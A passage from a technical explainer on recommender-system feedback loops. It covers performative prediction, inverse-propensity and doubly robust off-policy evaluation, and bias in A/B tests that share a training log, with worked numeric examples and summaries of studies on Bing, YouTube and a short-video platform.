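On Amazon, going from no adoption to full adoption raised the collective Gini coefficient from 0.71 to 0.95 with the SpectralCF recommender. The average similarity between customers more than doubled with SpectralCF and two other recommenders. In one example, coffee, the most popular item, gained 36% more purchases at 80% adoption than at 20%, while purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86%. On Last.fm, similarity rose by at most about 15%, and one recommender slightly reduced it. The effect of a feedback loop therefore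 depends heavily on the data and the recommender.

Individual Last.fm users spread their listening more evenly under full adoption than under no adoption. Under SpectralCF, this seems to be because they divided their listening more evenly among artists they already knew, while exploring little beyond them. But over the 24 months, individual diversity fell at every adoption rate on both datasets. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in individual diversity is illusory.

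Their data don't fully support that conclusion. Diversity also fell at a similar pace when the adoption rate was zero, so the recommender can't be the whole cause. When simulated users chose independently, 40% of their options were popular items and another 40% came from their own past consumption, which could narrow their choices without any recommender. Isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing runs with and without it over the same period. That comparison still shows more varied individual consumption on Last.fm.

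### Slow users, outside changes and costly deployments

The basic theory assumes that users have no memory. Perdomo and colleagues state that deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same data distribution. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) drops this assumption. Different groups learn about a new model and adapt to it at different rates, so the data may keep shifting even if the platform does not change the model again. *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021) gives the example of a loan applicant who needs months to build up a credit history after a lender changes its model.

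A better model can look worse at first if viewers respond to it slowly. Suppose the platform in the first example replaces the stable forecast of 2 with the optimal forecast of 4, but the mean and variance of viewing time move only a tenth of the remaining distance to their new levels each week. After one week, the mean is 2.1 and the variance is 1.8, so the loss has risen from 2 to 5.41. It does not fall below 2 until week 14, so engineers who judged the model by its latest loss after a three-month test would reject it.

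To allow for exogenous shift as well, Lee and Zrnic represent the data at time t as a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ

Pₜ is a distribution that the model does not affect, and αₜ is its share of the data. If that share stays at α, the condition for retraining to converge on a fixed target relaxes from ρ < 1 to (1 − α)ρ < 1. In Hardt's example with β = 1.2, the forecasts grew without limit. If half of all viewing in that example came from people who watch for 4 minutes regardless of the forecast, average watch time would be 4 + 0.6f, and retraining would settle at 10.

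This helps only if the outside component stays the same. When Pₜ changes, the stable model changes too, and retraining on the latest data always lags behind it. Lee and Zrnic bound the resulting shortfall by an amount proportional to the total distance the stable model moves, plus a constant. They also simulated borrowers who adjust their features to improve their credit scores, mixed with a second population that does not react to the model. A larger share of the second population reduced the shortfall when that population stayed the same, but increased it when that population changed at random in every round.

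Each deployment also takes time and effort. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their algorithm deploys a model, measures the slope of the loss on the resulting data and uses it to rule out a large part of the remaining candidates. For convex losses, it finds a mixture of models that is stable to within an error e after about d × ln(1/e) deployments, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters. They prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case when e is below 1/d.

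For a model with 17 parameters and an error of 0.01, that is about 80 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors, or a little over two years at three deployments a month. With a million parameters, the same formula gives 4.6 million deployments. The earlier low-regret method may then need fewer, since its error shrinks as 1/√T and reaches 0.01 after about 10,000 deployments, again ignoring constants. Both guarantees rely on convex losses. Farina and Perdomo construct a non-convex loss for which every mixture misses stability by at least 0.25.

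ByteDance updates its model every few minutes, so it could reach 10,000 updates within a couple of months. But users who need weeks to adapt would still be reacting to earlier models, so the data collected after each update would be a poor measure of its long-run effect.

Ordinary retraining can find a stable model, but to look for an optimal one, a platform has to change its model on purpose and measure what happens. In one method that Lee and Zrnic analyse, the platform deploys two slightly different versions, each to half of the population. In the watching example, a forecast of 1.9 would eventually have a loss of about 2.10, and a forecast of 2.1 a loss of about 1.90, so the platform would learn that a higher forecast reduces its loss. It could not learn this from retraining, which leaves the stable forecast of 2 unchanged. The comparison is reliable only if the people who get one version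 do not affect those who get the other, and if the test lasts long enough for both groups to adapt.

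## Estimating what users would have done with other recommendations

Testing a new recommender on live users is slow, and a bad one annoys them. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) reports that a controlled test of a change to Bing's advertising system typically took a couple of months. Engineers would therefore like to use existing logs to estimate how users would have responded to a different policy. Researchers call this *off-policy evaluation*. The standard methods can correct for the old policy's choice of what to show, but not for how those choices changed users' later behavior.

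### One response out of many

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel et al., 2016) compares recommending an item to giving a patient a drug. A doctor sees how the patient does on that drug, but not how they would have done on another. Similarly, a viewer has a possible response Y(a) to each item a that the app might show, but the log contains only the response to the item the app showed. Statisticians call these possible responses *potential outcomes*.

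The value of a policy π is the average response it would get,

V(π) = Σₓ P(x) Σₐ π(a | x) · E[Y(a) | x]

where π(a | x) is the probability that the policy shows item a to user x. The log is a poor guide to this average because, as Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) put it in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, such data are both biased towards the old policy's favourites and incomplete.

Simple averages can also mislead because of *confounding*, which occurs when something influences both what the system shows and how people respond. Bottou and colleagues give an example from Bing. The second ad on a results page got clicks on 7.5% of pages where the system predicted many clicks on the top ad, and on 6.2% of pages where it predicted few. A strong top ad therefore seemed to help the ad below it. But the pattern reversed when they also split the pages by the predicted clicks on the second ad.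 Below a strong top ad, the second ad got clicks less often, both when few clicks were predicted for it (4.8% against 5.1%) and when many were (15.6% against 18.1%). The likely explanation is that people searching for something to buy click more on every ad. Another, unrecorded cause could reverse the conclusion again.

Randomisation removes this worry, because no hidden cause can influence a choice that the platform makes at random with known probabilities. The probability that the old policy showed item a to user x is the *propensity* π₀(a | x). Estimating a new policy's value also requires *overlap*, which means that the old policy had some chance of showing each user every item that the new policy might show them.

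### Weighting by the inverse of the propensity

Suppose half of a platform's users are fans of item A, who click on it 80% of the time, and the other half are casual viewers, who click 30% of the time. The old policy showed A to fans with probability 0.9 and to casual viewers with probability 0.2. If the platform showed A to everyone, the click rate would be 55%. A log of 10,000 visits would contain, on average:

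| Users | Visits | Views of A | Clicks on A | Propensity | Clicks ÷ propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 5,000 | 4,500 | 3,600 | 0.9 | 4,000 |
| Casual viewers | 5,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 0.2 | 1,500 |
| All | 10,000 | 5,500 | 3,900 | | 5,500 |

The raw click rate of 3,900/5,500, or 71%, is too high because most people who saw A were fans. *Inverse propensity weighting* divides each click by its propensity, so a casual viewer who saw A also represents four others who did not. The weighted clicks add up to 5,500 over 10,000 visits, which gives the correct rate of 55%.

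For a general policy, the estimate is the average of wᵢyᵢ over all logged visits, where yᵢ is the response and

wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)

The proof takes one line. Since the old policy shows item a with probability π₀(a | x), the expected value of wY is

Σₓ P(x) Σₐ π₀(a | x) · [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] · E[Y(a) | x] = V(π)

The old policy's probabilities cancel, provided none is zero where the new policy's probability is positive. The replay method for Yahoo's news log works for the same reason. Every article in that log had the same probability of being shown, so all matching records could have equal weight.

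The analyst doesn't need to know who the fans are, as long as the platform stored the probability of showing A, 0.9 or 0.2, with each visit. Without those probabilities, an analyst might use the overall share of visits on which A appeared, 0.55, and would get 71% again.

Bottou and colleagues tested the method on 22 million Bing result pages. An ad appears in the most prominent part of the page only if its score clears a threshold. For five weeks, the system multiplied these thresholds by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74. By reweighting the pages, the team could estimate the clicks and revenue that other thresholds would have produced, including thresholds that varied with the search. They also served a separate set of pages with thresholds about 18% lower, and the results closely matched the estimates. The randomness slightly increased the number of prominent ads but had no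 significant effect on clicks or revenue.

Bing's engineers knew the propensities because they had created them. When users decide which films or songs to rate, the analyst has to estimate the propensities. Schnabel and colleagues did this for Yahoo's song ratings, which are missing not at random. They used a small sample of ratings for randomly chosen songs to estimate how likely people were to rate a song, given the number of stars they would give it. A standard model trained with the resulting weights had a mean squared error of 0.99 on randomly chosen songs, compared with 1.89 without weights.

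On ratings of coats by 290 people, the weights reduced the error only from 1.20 to 1.09. The researchers had estimated the propensities for this dataset from recorded facts such as the shopper's age and the type of coat, not from the ratings themselves. This may partly explain the smaller gain, since such facts don't fully capture shoppers' tendency to look at coats they like.

Ignoring the propensities can reverse a comparison between two models. Schnabel and colleagues simulated film ratings in which people mostly rated what they liked. One model mistook some one-star films for five-star films, and its true average error was 0.102 stars. Another mistook some four-star films for five-star films, and its true average error was 0.026 stars. Unweighted estimates from the logged ratings were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse model look far better, whereas the weighted estimates matched the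 true errors.

### What rare choices cost

Dividing by small probabilities makes an estimate noisy. In the example with fans and casual viewers, the standard error from 10,000 visits is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.5 if the platform had shown A to everyone. If the old policy had shown A to casual viewers only 1% of the time, about 50 of them would have seen it and 15 would have clicked. Dividing by 0.01 makes each of those clicks count as 100, so one click more or less would move the estimate by a percentage point, and the standard error would rise to 3.9 points.

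Analysts often summarise the problem with the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw². The 5,500 views of A in the original example are worth about 3,300 equally weighted views. If the propensity for casual viewers were 1%, there would be 4,550 views of A, worth about 200 equally weighted views.

*Clipping* limits the noise by capping the weights. With a cap of 50, casual viewers in the 1% example count half as much as they should, so the estimate averages 47.5% instead of 55%. Clipping can help when the log is small but hurt when it is large, because more data reduces the noise but not the bias. In this example, it reduces the typical error (bias and noise together) from 12.3 points to 9.8 with 1,000 visits, but raises it from 3.9 points to 7.8 with 10,000.

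Clipping also favours items that the old policy showed often. Aouali and Sakhi (2025), in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, work out which policy each estimator would prefer given unlimited data. One common form of clipping treats every propensity below some limit, say 0.01, as if it were equal to that limit. An item with a click rate of 50% that the old policy showed 0.1% of the time then appears to have a click rate of 5%, and ranks below a frequently shown item with a click rate of 6%.

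Bottou and colleagues drop the records with the largest weights and calculate how far off this could make the estimate. In the 1% example, dropping the casual viewers would leave an estimate of 40%. The remaining weights would average 0.5 instead of 1, so the remaining records would represent only half of the new policy's traffic. The people in the other half might never click or always click, so the true rate lies between 40% and 90%, apart from sampling error. Engineers can reduce the sampling error by collecting more of the same data, but to narrow this range they need to randomise differently.

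*Self-normalisation* divides the weighted clicks by the sum of the weights instead of the number of visits. Suppose that, in the original example, 1,100 casual viewers happen to see A instead of 1,000, and that everyone who sees it clicks. The weights add up to 10,500, so ordinary weighting gives an impossible click rate of 105%, while self-normalisation gives 100%. Self-normalisation introduces a small bias, which was negligible in the simulations by Schnabel and colleagues.

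None of this helps if the old policy never showed A to casual viewers. Ordinary weighting then gives 40%, as if no casual viewer would click, and self-normalisation gives 80%, as if every viewer were a fan. The true click rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, however much data the platform collects under that policy. A policy with no randomness has this problem for every item it did not choose.

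Noise does more damage when an algorithm searches through many policies, because it may select one whose estimate is too high by luck. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore add a penalty for uncertainty. Their algorithm minimises

estimated loss + λ √(variance / n)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A policy that relies on rarely shown items has a high variance, so it needs a clearly better estimate to win.

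They also found that the choice of loss scale matters. If a skip has a loss of 1 and a click has a loss of 0, a policy that would have chosen none of the logged items has an estimated loss of zero, the best possible. Scoring a click as −1 and a skip as 0 fixes this, because zero is then the worst possible estimate. But they note that without overlap, learning can still produce a poor policy even with unlimited data.

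### Adding a model of the responses

Engineers can avoid weights by fitting a model r̂(x, a) that predicts responses, and averaging its predictions for the items that the new policy would show. This *direct method* is much less noisy, but its accuracy depends on the model, which may have little data on the items that the new policy would show more often.

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine the two approaches. Their *doubly robust estimator* is the average of

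r̂(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ · (yᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ))

over the log, where r̂(x, π) is the response that the model predicts under the new policy. The weights now apply only to the model's errors.

In the original example, suppose a crude model predicts a 50% click rate for everyone, so the direct estimate is 50%. Fans click 30 percentage points more often than predicted and casual viewers 20 points less often. The average correction is therefore 5 points, and the doubly robust estimate is 55%.

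Suppose the platform has also recorded the casual viewers' propensity as 0.25 instead of 0.2. Weighting alone gives 52%, and the doubly robust estimate is 57%. The bias of the doubly robust estimate is the model's error times the relative error in the propensity, averaged over users. That product is 0.2 × 0.2 for casual viewers and zero for fans, which averages to 2 points. The bias disappears if either the model or the propensities are right.

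The reduction in noise is often modest, because even a perfect model of click rates can't predict which individuals will click. In the 1% example, such a model would reduce the standard error only from 3.9 to 3.3 points. Jeunen (2025), in *Meta Off-Policy Estimation*, notes that the doubly robust method does not always help in practice, and proposes a weighted average of several estimators, with weights based on their variances and correlations. On recommendation data from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, the resulting confidence interval was 47% as wide as the best single estimator's, a reduction that would otherwise have required about four times as much data.

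Some responses, such as purchases, may reach the log weeks late. *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (Takehi, Asami and colleagues, 2025) uses clicks and viewing time to predict the missing purchases, then corrects the predictions with the purchases that have arrived. This reduces noise without adding bias if the old policy could have shown every item and the platform knows how likely each purchase is to be missing.

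### Large catalogues and several stages

If a policy picks evenly among a million videos, a weight can reach a million. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) points out that real logs cover only a small fraction of a large catalogue, so overlap fails too. The number of choices is far larger for rankings. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) treats a whole ranking as one choice, and there are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to fill ten positions from 100 videos.

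One remedy is to group similar items and weight by the probability of the group. If the million videos form 1,000 equal groups, the largest weight falls from a million to 1,000. But Aouali and Sakhi show that this method, called marginalised IPS, can only find the group with the best average response under the old policy, and can't distinguish a very good video from worse ones in the same group. Newer variants use a response model to choose within each group and keep the weights for choosing between groups.

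Aouali and Sakhi argue that better estimates are not enough to produce better policies. A learning algorithm improves a policy in small steps, and with weighted estimates it can stall for a number of steps proportional to the size of the catalogue, or settle on one of a great many poor solutions. They recommend a simpler objective, the average of

g(yᵢ, π₀) · log π(aᵢ | xᵢ)

where g is larger for better responses. For simple policies, this has no poor local peaks where the algorithm could get stuck. In tests with catalogues of 60,000 to a million items, ease of training predicted the quality of the learned policy better than the accuracy of the estimator did. The objective does not estimate how good the policy is, though, so the platform still needs off-policy evaluation or a live test before it deploys the result.

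Propensities are harder to calculate when retrieval and ranking are separate stages, because the probability of showing an item is a sum over every candidate set that retrieval might have produced (*Towards Two-Stage Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, 2025). *CASP* (Chapagain, 2026) simplifies this by treating retrieval as a choice among a few candidate generators. If the old system used one generator 10% of the time and then picked one item from its candidates 5% of the time, a record of those two choices would get a weight of 1/(0.10 × 0.05) = 200 when evaluating a policy that always makes both.

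Chapagain subtracts a penalty proportional to the average squared weight from the doubly robust estimate, which favors policies that the log covers well. This method doesn't always pick the policy with the highest value, and Chapagain does not claim it should. Chapagain also proves that choosing a generator by its retrieval score alone can be arbitrarily bad, since a generator with a high score may leave out the items the ranker would have used best.

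Platforms often have no propensities. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, explain that many systems draw an item at random without calculating its probability, because doing so takes a lot of computation for a large catalogue. They suggest storing one item that the system could have shown but didn't, along with its probability relative to the item shown. Each pair is then an experiment with known odds, even if nobody can reconstruct why the system considered those two items for that user. Over many pairs, an analyst can estimate the effect of a feature such as a smile in a profile photo. The estimate also includes the effects of whatever else tends to come with smiles in the photos that the algorithm selects.

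In large advertising systems, auctions, filters and business rules also influence which ads appear, so an ad's propensity may not even be well defined. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IPS*, a paper from Meta, instead train a classifier to guess which policy produced each logged or simulated ad view. If the classifier gives a probability of 60% to the new policy and 20% to the old one, such a view is three times as common under the new policy, and it gets three times the weight when they train the response model. (With several new policies, they average the ratios.)

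The classifier also estimates how many of a new policy's ad views would have been very unlikely under the old one. If there are too many, the team tests the policy live. On Meta's production traffic, the weighted model was better than an unweighted one at picking the best policy.

### What the weights leave uncorrected

All of these methods correct for P(a | x), which a policy sets directly. They take P(x), the mix of users and situations, from the old log, and they assume that P(y | x, a) will stay the same.

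The two-item feed meets every other requirement, since the engineers inserted clickbait at random in 1% of positions. But one-step weighting repeats the engineers' original mistake and predicts a click rate of about 0.7 for constant clickbait, when the real rate is 0.3. Recording the previous item does not change the prediction, because the method still averages over the situations in the old log, where 99% of items follow a substantive one.

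One-step weighting can also get the sign of a small change's effect wrong. Suppose 10% of the feed is clickbait, the click rate is 48.9%, and the engineers consider raising the clickbait share to 12%. One-step weighting predicts that the click rate will rise to 49.3%, but it will fall to 48.7%.

The founding papers state this assumption explicitly. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) write that users and situations arrive "with no dependence on actions taken previously", and contrast this with medicine, where a treatment can affect a patient's later condition. Bottou and colleagues call it the *isolation assumption*. They estimate what would have happened "without incurring user or advertiser reactions", and recommend tracking other measures, such as human judgements of ad relevance, in case the reactions matter.

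The test at Bing was designed to be consistent with the assumption. It randomised individual page views rather than users, so the same person could see pages with different thresholds. The close match between estimates and results is good evidence that weighting corrects for the old system's choices, but it is not evidence of how people would behave after months of seeing more ads.

The advertising company Criteo may have run into this problem. Gilotte, Aouali and colleagues describe a system that chooses the layout of banner ads in *Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification* (2025). They trained a policy to maximise the weighted estimate, and the estimate on data held back from training indicated with confidence that the policy was better than the existing system. Its live results did not match that estimate. They suspect that small effects of earlier banners on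 later clicks caused the mismatch, but they have not confirmed this and can't explain why other methods were less affected.

### Weighting whole sequences

In principle, the solution is to treat the entire sequence of items as the treatment. The potential outcome at step t becomes Yₜ(a₁, …, aₜ), the response after that particular history, and the weight becomes a product,

w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) / π₀(aₜ | hₜ)

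where hₜ is everything that has happened to the user before step t. Given the same history, the user responds in the same way under either policy, so the probabilities of the responses cancel and only the policies' own probabilities remain.

For the two-item feed, pairs of items are enough because readers react only to the current item and the one before. If clickbait fills 10% of positions at random, 1% of pairs are two clickbait items. Readers click on the second item in these pairs 30% of the time, and each such pair has a weight of 100. This gives the correct estimate, 0.01 × 0.3 × 100 = 0.3.

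If users remember more, the weights soon become unusable. At a 10% clickbait share, a run of ten clickbait items has a weight of ten billion. Kuaishou's 50 billion interactions a day, divided into runs of ten, would contain one such run every two days, and the whole estimate would depend on that run.

Sequence weighting is much more practical for small changes. If the share of clickbait rises from 10% to 12%, a clickbait item has a weight of 1.2 and a substantive item about 0.98. Over sequences of 100 items, the effective sample size is 64% of the actual number of sequences. Over 1,000 items, it is about 1%. A platform could therefore estimate the effect of a slight adjustment over a few sessions, but not of a very different feed over a year.

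Weighting shorter sequences of recommendations reduces the noise, but assumes that users forget earlier items. If users remember ten items and engineers weight only pairs, the estimate will be precise but may be wrong. Even weighting each user's full history would miss effects that pass between people, such as when a new policy changes which videos creators make for everyone.

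## Randomised experiments on platforms: what they measure and what they found

A live test has a major advantage over an estimate from old logs because users react to the new recommendations for as long as the test lasts. In the two-item feed, engineers could show half of the readers only clickbait and the other half only substantive items. They would measure click rates of about 30% for clickbait and 50% for substantive items, and keep the substantive feed. This test would measure each item's effect on the next, which their earlier test of single items did not.

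Platforms call such a comparison an *A/B test*. A random share of users (the treatment group) gets a new algorithm, the others (the control group) keep the old one, and engineers compare the two groups' average outcomes. They usually want to know how the platform would do if everyone had the new algorithm instead of the old one. The test answers that question only if each person's outcome doesn't depend on which group other people are in. Statisticians call such dependence *interference*.

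Some interference comes from contact between users, as when someone in the treatment group sends a video to a friend in the control group. Creators may also respond to the new algorithm by making videos that both groups see. But a recommender can cause interference even between strangers, because the old and new algorithms usually train on the same log.

### Two algorithms, one log

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error *symbiosis bias*. Suppose an old algorithm has a click rate of 30%. A new one explores more, which immediately lowers its click rate by one point, but training on its data would raise any algorithm's click rate by four points. If everyone had the new algorithm, the click rate would be 29 + 4 = 33%. In a test with two equal groups and a shared log, half of the data come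 from the new algorithm, so both groups gain two points. The new algorithm gets 31% and the old one 32%, so the engineers reject the better algorithm.

A simple version of the model that Brennan and colleagues propose describes this in general:

outcome for person i = β(i's algorithm) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · γ(j's algorithm)

Here β is what an algorithm achieves without the new data, γ is the value of the data it generates, and wᵢⱼ measures how strongly person j's data influence person i's recommendations. The full version lets γ depend on which algorithm uses the data and adds a term for the size of the catalogue. If each person's weights add up to one and the groups are equal, the measured difference is wrong by γ(old) − γ(new). In the example this error is 0 − 4 = −4, so a true gain of three points is measured as a loss of one.

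One remedy is to train each algorithm only on data from its own users, which engineers call a *data-diverted* test. But each algorithm then has half as much data as it would have after a full launch. The new one gains two points instead of four, so it correctly wins the test, but its margin of 31% to 30% is too small.

In a *cluster-randomised* test, engineers group people who watch similar things and assign each group to one of the two algorithms. If 80% of the data that shape a person's recommendations come from their own cluster, the other 20% still come from a mix of both algorithms, and the error shrinks from four points to 0.8.

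| Test | New algorithm | Old algorithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same algorithm | 33% | 30% | +3 points |
| Shared log | 31% | 32% | −1 point |
| Separate logs | 31% | 30% | +1 point |
| Clusters | 32.6% | 30.4% | +2.2 points |

A third design divides the videos as well as the users, so that each group sees only half the catalogue. This blocks more of the interference, but a smaller catalogue may hurt one algorithm more than the other. Platforms can also switch everyone back and forth between the two algorithms. Brennan and colleagues note that effects then carry over from one period to the next, and that the method needs a lot of traffic for short periods, which platforms dislike.

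They compared the first three designs in a simulation with 100 users, 1,000 items and four recommenders, including a random one and one given every user's tastes. In the worst cases, a test with a shared log overstated by nearly a factor of ten how often users accepted an algorithm's recommendations. All three designs reduced the bias. In the setting they report most fully, dividing both users and items reduced it most and clustering reduced it least. Clustering did not create a new bias in the opposite direction, but it made the estimates noisier.

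Brennan and colleagues also looked for the bias on a large commercial recommender. The platform had randomly assigned whole countries, with a quarter of the test in treatment, and boosted recently published content in the treated countries. In control countries with a history of watching the same content as treated countries, users watched more recent content during the test than users in other control countries, although the platform had not changed their algorithm. In treated countries, the overlap made almost no difference. One would expect this pattern if data about new videos passed from the treatment algorithm to the control algorithm and little useful data passed back. The evidence is a correlation across countries, before and during one test, and they do not present it as rigorous proof. Countries that watch the same videos might, for example, also share a taste for the videos released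 that month.

### Reweighting the shared log

Separate logs waste data, so *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) proposes keeping all of the data but weighting them differently for each algorithm. In its example, a platform ranks videos by blending the predictions of two models, one for whether the viewer will finish a video and one for how long they will watch. A new blend that puts more weight on viewing time recommends more long videos. Those videos enter the common log and alter both models' predictions, which changes what the control group sees.

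Like the classifier that Meta's engineers used, a small extra model estimates G(x), the probability that a logged recommendation with features x came from the treatment group. If the treatment group makes up a share p of users, each record gets the weights

for the new algorithm: G(x) / p

for the old algorithm: (1 − G(x)) / (1 − p)

Suppose the groups are equal, and long videos make up 60% of views under the new algorithm and 40% under the old one. Long videos are then 50% of the combined log, and a view of one has a 60% chance of coming from the treatment group. That view gets a weight of 1.2 when training the new algorithm's model and 0.8 when training the old one's, which restores the shares of 60% and 40%. Both models still learn from every view. Si proves that, among weights that restore the right distribution, these have the smallest average square, so they waste the least data.

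In simulated tests with 1.28 million users each, Si compared the methods by how far they misjudged the new algorithm's effect on the share of short videos. Training on the pooled log produced an average error of 1.8 percentage points. The average error was 1.1 points when both models were frozen during the test and 0.2 points with weighting. Training on separate logs produced an average error of 0.3 points in the other direction, but results varied nearly four times as much from test to test as with weighting. When 20% of users were in the treatment group, the average error with separate logs rose to 1.9 points.

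Weighting produces too many false positives. When the two groups get identical algorithms, a test at the usual 5% level should find a difference about one time in 20. For the share of short videos, this happened in 4% of simulated tests with the pooled log, 45% with weighting and 94% with separate logs. The probable reason is that everyone in a group depends on the same trained model. If one model happens to drift towards short videos, it shifts thousands of people together, but the standard formula treats them as independent observations. For viewing time and finishing rates, weighting gave false positives in 9% and 11% of tests. Engineers who use weighting therefore need a different way to calculate confidence intervals, which Si leaves to future work.

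### When a shared log still picks the winner

Companies often need to know only which algorithm is better, not by how much. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, ask when an ordinary test correctly identifies the better algorithm. They model each recommender as a bandit algorithm. In each round, two users arrive, each algorithm serves one of them, and both responses go into a shared log.

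Their main example of a bad algorithm is the greedy one, which always shows the item with the best average so far. Suppose two items have click rates of 80% and 20%, the values in their simulations. The greedy algorithm first shows each item once. With probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, the first user skips the better item and the second clicks on the worse one. The better item then has an average of zero, and the worse item's average can never fall to zero, so the algorithm shows the worse item forever. Over a million users, this case alone reduces the expected number of clicks by 0.04 × 0.6 × 1,000,000 = 24,000.

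In a shared test against an algorithm that explores, the greedy algorithm no longer gets stuck on the worse item. The exploring algorithm keeps showing the better item, the clicks enter the log, and the greedy algorithm switches to that item. Li and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm's expected loss then stays below a fixed limit however long the test runs. The exploring algorithm must still show some users the worse item, so its losses keep growing, at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. The greedy algorithm therefore wins the test, but if the company then deploys it to all users, exploration stops.

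If the worse algorithm is instead worse because it explores too much, the test still identifies the better one. The excess exploration hurts the worse algorithm's results with or without a shared log. Li and colleagues prove this for two standard families of exploring algorithms. Sharing a log is therefore riskiest when engineers test whether to explore less.

They also propose watching the overall average as a company raises a new algorithm's share of traffic, which companies usually do in steps. If the average falls as the apparent winner gets more traffic, the test may have picked the wrong algorithm. In the example with click rates of 33% and 30%, the old algorithm wins the shared test by one percentage point. But as its share of users rises from 50% to 90%, the overall click rate falls from 31.5% to 30.3%, because less of the log comes from the algorithm that explores.

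The warning has limits in practice. A holiday could also lower the average between two steps. The greedy algorithm needs so little help that the problem might appear only when it has almost all the traffic. The theory also assumes that each item's click rate is fixed, so it does not cover the two-item feed or any other case in which past recommendations change people's responses.

### A reminder to go to sleep

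*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang) analyses a campaign against late-night viewing that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran in spring 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos, mostly under 30 seconds, telling viewers it was late and time for bed. For eight days, the platform raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost ended once a user had received one reminder, so it altered at most one recommendation per person, on a platform that serves a typical user about 400 videos a day.

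The researchers followed 100,000 users from each group. About 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. During the campaign, night use in the whole treatment group was 14.75% higher than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. In a week-by-week analysis, night use was about 13.8% higher in the campaign week and between 3.6% and 6.9% higher in later weeks. It was still 3.6% higher in week eight. Total use stayed 0.8 to 1% higher for six weeks and was then indistinguishable from the control group's.

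These effects are surprisingly large for one short video. If they came entirely from people who got a reminder because of the boost, total use among those people rose by about 13.5%. The estimates for the campaign week treat each user's eight days as separate observations, which overstates their precision, but both effects would still be clearly above zero if the standard errors were three times as large. In checks on the design, the treatment had no effect, as expected, on people who never opened the app at night or on the viewing of live streams, which the feed's ranking does not control.

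Luo, Yao and Zhang conclude that the system detected tastes users already had. In their account, the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and rarely showed them such videos until the boost forced it to explore. Those users responded, the model updated, and their feeds stayed different after the campaign ended.

Three findings support this reading. First, the mix of recommended videos changed for weeks, and the categories that gained most were those that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign. The share of games, for example, rose by about 4% of its former level, while that of books fell by 2.4%. Second, the rate at which people watched what the feed offered rose in almost every category, with no significant link to celebrity content. If the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities, one would expect this rate to rise most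 in related categories. Third, the effect on the share of celebrity videos was largest for users who had previously received a moderate amount of them, for whom the system presumably had most to learn. This last finding is weak evidence because none of the differences between the groups is statistically significant.

The size of the changes is harder to explain. Celebrity videos rose from 2.03% of recommendations to about 2.06%. Even if the whole increase went to the people the boost reached, each of them would have received less than one extra video a day. Better matching between categories can't easily explain a 15% jump in night use, so better choices of videos within each category must account for most of it. The researchers inferred these better choices from the higher watching rate and did not observe them directly.

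A simpler possibility is that a friendly video at 2 a.m. kept some people watching, and staying up late became a habit. Night-time viewers may prefer games and anime, so more night sessions would change the daily mix of recommendations even if the system learned nothing new about anyone. Luo, Yao and Zhang argue that habit would repeat old viewing patterns instead of reshaping the feed across categories, but they compare the mix over whole days, without separating night from daytime. A stronger test would boost the reminders for two groups and train the model on the responses of only one. If the effect lasted only in that group, training on those responses would be the cause.

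Interference probably makes the estimates too small. The control group's recommendations came from a model that also trained on the treatment group's responses, so the control group may have received some of the same changes. The researchers expect this spillover to be modest because only 10% of users were in the treatment group.

### Changing the log behind the viewer's back

An experiment on YouTube comes closer to isolating the recommender's effect. In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,142 frequent users who agreed to install a browser extension for four weeks. In the second and third weeks, the extension played news videos in a hidden tab every ten minutes for one randomly assigned group. YouTube recorded the videos as watched, but the participants did not see them. A second group saw banners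 about the benefits of following the news, and a third group got neither.

In the first group, news rose from 7.9% of recommendations to 16.4%, and from 4.5% of the videos people watched to 18.7%. The banners had no detectable effect on viewing. In the fourth week, after the extension had stopped playing videos, news still made up 19% of the first group's recommendations and 8.7% of their viewing. Nobody watched the planted videos, so they can't have persuaded people to watch more news. The false log entries were enough to change the recommendations, which then changed what people watched. This makes the learning mechanism in the sleep-reminder study more plausible, though that study was on a different platform.

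Viewing of news fell by half in the last week while recommendations of news did not fall, so the number of recommendations can't fully explain the drop in viewing. The analysis covers the 1,188 people who used YouTube enough during the study. Choosing participants by what they did after treatment began can bias a comparison, but Yu and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how many people they excluded.

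Watching several times as much news for two weeks is a large change in behaviour, but it had no detectable effect on the attitudes measured in the final survey. The survey covered political participation, false beliefs, hostility between parties and support for democratic norms.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

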